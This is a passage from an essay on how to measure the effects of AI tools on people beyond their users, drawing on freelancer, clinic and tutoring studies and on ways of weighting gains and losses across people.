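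Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. For coding jobs, they used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on the proposal. Before chatbots became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job.

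After chatbots spread, employers were much less willing to pay extra for workers who sent tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the work would get done. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort to write.

To estimate who gains and loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data collected before chatbots. They then removed the information in proposals altogether and simulated who would get the jobs:

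| Measure | Change without informative proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Freelancers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | up by less than 1% |
| Everyone's total benefit | −1% |

Without the signal, freelancers compete mainly on price. Able freelancers tend to ask for higher pay, and employers can tell little about their ability from profiles and past reviews. Employers get worse workers on average but pay them less, so the two changes roughly cancel out for employers.

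These results come from a simulation of an extreme case in which proposals carry no information. The simulation leaves out other effects of AI, such as making freelancers faster at the work itself. Employers can also respond, for instance by asking for a short paid test. Even so, the study identifies a loss that an ordinary trial would miss. If researchers gave a chatbot to a few applicants while everyone else wrote their own letters, employers would still trust good letters and those few would benefit. Employers would begin to distrust good letters only when many applicants used the tool, and this would also hurt applicants who wrote their own.

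### Bargaining and complaints

In a negotiation, part of one side's gain is usually the other side's loss. Suppose a seller would accept $4,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $5,000. They would have agreed on $4,600, but a chatbot helps the buyer get it for $4,300, so she gains $300 at the seller's expense. If the chatbot's tough message had made the seller walk away, the two would have lost $1,000 between them, including $400 for the buyer. A chatbot can increase their combined gain only by finding something that matters more to one side than to the other, such as an earlier collection date. A trial that records only the buyer's price can't show whether a chatbot does this or just gets sellers to accept less.

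Most research that measures outcomes for both sides of a negotiation still studies AI agents bargaining with each other. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues reported a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other well over 100,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The deals had no consequences for real people, so the competition can't show how a real seller would fare.

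Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that those apparently written with AI were more likely to win some form of relief from the company. That may be a pure gain if the complaints were justified and would otherwise have failed because they were badly written. But if a company has a fixed number of staff to handle complaints, people who write their own may wait longer. A search for this section turned up no trial that followed both the people who complain with AI and the people they compete with or complain about.

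### Asking the patient instead of the clinician

When a professional uses AI, it is usually meant to help someone else. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, which runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types notes. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a more serious one, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

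*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The researchers randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to see warnings from an AI tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 patients.

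All 36 clinicians with the AI tool who answered a survey thought it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered, and a study would need roughly three times as many answers to detect a difference of that size reliably.

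Patients' reactions weren't a reliable guide to the quality of their care either. Of the patients who got inappropriate medicines, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they wanted. Asking the people affected therefore doesn't remove the problem with satisfaction ratings.

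Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patients' health in a larger, randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged case by case. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and made more appropriate treatment plans. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%), and patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

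After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the comparison group saw 401. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the 23% as a fall in treatment failures, which is true only after adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care.

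Better decisions might not have led to detectably better health for several reasons. Most patients with a cough recover whatever the clinician does. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, experts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases. Clinicians with and without the tool also worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned, and this spillover may have narrowed the gap between the two groups. In the earlier study, one clinician said the improvement in notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A trial that varied the share of clinicians with the tool from clinic to clinic could measure this spillover.

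### Testing the pupils instead of the tutors

Tutor CoPilot is a tool for human tutors who teach maths by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to see suggested replies based on how experienced teachers respond, then edit or ignore them. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils in a school district in the southern United States over two months.

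Each session ended with a short test. Pupils passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with other tutors, a difference of 4 points (interval 1 to 7). The gain was largest among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, who passed in 65% of sessions when the tutor had the tool and 56% when the tutor did not. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning and less often gave generic praise. Wang and colleagues estimate that the tool costs about $20 per tutor per year.

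Pupils rated sessions almost 4.8 out of 5 on average whether or not the tutor had the tool, though ratings that high had little room to rise. A company that relied on them would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The researchers originally planned to judge the tool by end-of-year maths scores, but found no detectable improvement. An improvement would have been hard to detect because pupils changed tutors from session to session. Most had some tutors with the tool and some without, and what they learned with one kind of tutor could help them with the other. Wang and colleagues estimate from the link between session tests and later scores that a full year with the tool might raise maths scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is very little. A follow-up trial would have to assign pupils rather than tutors and keep each pupil with the same kind of tutor all year.

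### Adding up different people's changes

Once researchers have measured everyone, they still need a way to decide whether a tool did more good than harm. They can write the total as a weighted sum,

total = Σ *w*ᵢ × Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is how much the tool changed person *i*'s life, compared with a world without the tool, and *w*ᵢ is how much that change counts. The changes have to be in the same unit. Nobody can add a job to three points on a mood questionnaire without first deciding how many points the job is worth.

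Suppose a company compares how three versions of a chatbot affect people's well-being, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The 100 users start at 70. Their chats also affect 100 friends, colleagues and rivals, who start at 40. Version B badly harms one more person, who also starts at 40.

| Version | Each user | Each other person | One more person | Total, equal weights | Total, triple weight below 50 |
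|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −1 | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| B | +1 | +2 | −35 | 265 | 595 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 0 | 200 | 400 |

With equal weights, the company should choose version A. If changes count three times as much for people who start below 50, it should choose B. If it also rejects any version in which someone loses more than 20 points, that eliminates B, and it should choose C, which has the higher total of the two that remain.

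The case for *equal weights* is that a point of well-being is worth the same whoever has it. A user's gain shouldn't count for more because she pays for the subscription, or for less because she is already happy. With equal weights, researchers also don't have to choose numbers that could determine the result. But version A can then count as better even if it benefits people who are doing well at the expense of people who are doing badly, as long as the gains are larger than the losses.

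The *priority view*, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This fits how many people think about public money, where help for someone who can't pay the rent comes before the same help for someone with savings. Researchers have no way to determine whether the weight on benefits to worse-off people should be 3, 2 or 1.2, but they can report the weight at which the verdict changes. In the example, B overtakes A once the weight passes about 1.9, so readers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree about the choice.

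Giving priority to poorer people also changes the verdict on the 200 applicants. With equal weights, moving ten jobs from one group to another adds up to zero. If a job counts double for poorer applicants and the tool helps them, the total is 10 × 2 − 10 × 1 = +10. If it helps the richer ones instead, the total is −10. The same tool might therefore do good if it is free in a public library but do harm if it requires a subscription. The freelancers are a harder case, because in Galdin and Silbert's model jobs move to less able people, who aren't necessarily poorer.

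The argument for a *veto for serious harm* is that nobody experiences the total of everyone's gains and losses, so small gains to a hundred others don't compensate the person who loses 35 points under version B. T. M. Scanlon illustrated this in 1998 with a technician trapped in a television station, who is getting painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Most people think the station should rescue him however many millions are watching, though with enough viewers the total would favor continuing the broadcast.

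Taken literally, a veto would rule out almost any widely used tool, because among millions of users someone will suffer serious harm. In the sample of red warnings from AI Consult, experts judged 11 of 1,000 unsafe and inappropriate. Withdrawing the tool for that reason would bring back the errors it prevents, some of which are also serious. A more workable veto would limit the *risk* a tool imposes on any one person, or apply only to harms they cannot avoid or contest, such as an eviction based on a false accusation. Developers' rules on third parties already contain some limits of this kind.

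### Who tends to be missing

Leaving someone out of the sum gives that person a weight of zero, which no version of these three rules allows. People are usually left out because they are hard to find. The French researchers pointed out that displacement is difficult to detect when it is spread over a large population. If the ten applicants who lose out come from a group of 100, the group's hiring rate falls by 10 points. If they come from a national pool of 100,000, it falls by only 0.01 points. Ten people are out of work in both cases, but no trial could detect the smaller drop.

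Others are missing because of how studies recruit. The second Penda trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment and those whom researchers couldn't contact later. These exclusions had good ethical and practical reasons, but they removed some of the people with the most to gain or lose. People in the waiting room don't appear in either study. In the first, a typical visit took 16 minutes with AI Consult and 13 without, which may have meant a longer wait for the next patient. In the later trial, typical visits took 11 minutes in both groups.

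When people use AI for personal advice, the people left out of the measurements are mostly those they have relationships with. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, surveyed only the people who gave up AI. If a daughter calls her mother less often because of ChatGPT, the mother loses those calls too. She may be lonelier than her daughter, and a priority rule would then give her loss more weight.

Researchers who can't reach people outside the conversation can still calculate how large those people's losses would have to be to change the conclusion. A study of version A that measured only users would find a total gain of 600 points. With equal weights, an average loss of 6 points among the 100 other people would cancel that gain. If their losses count triple, an average loss of 2 points would be enough.
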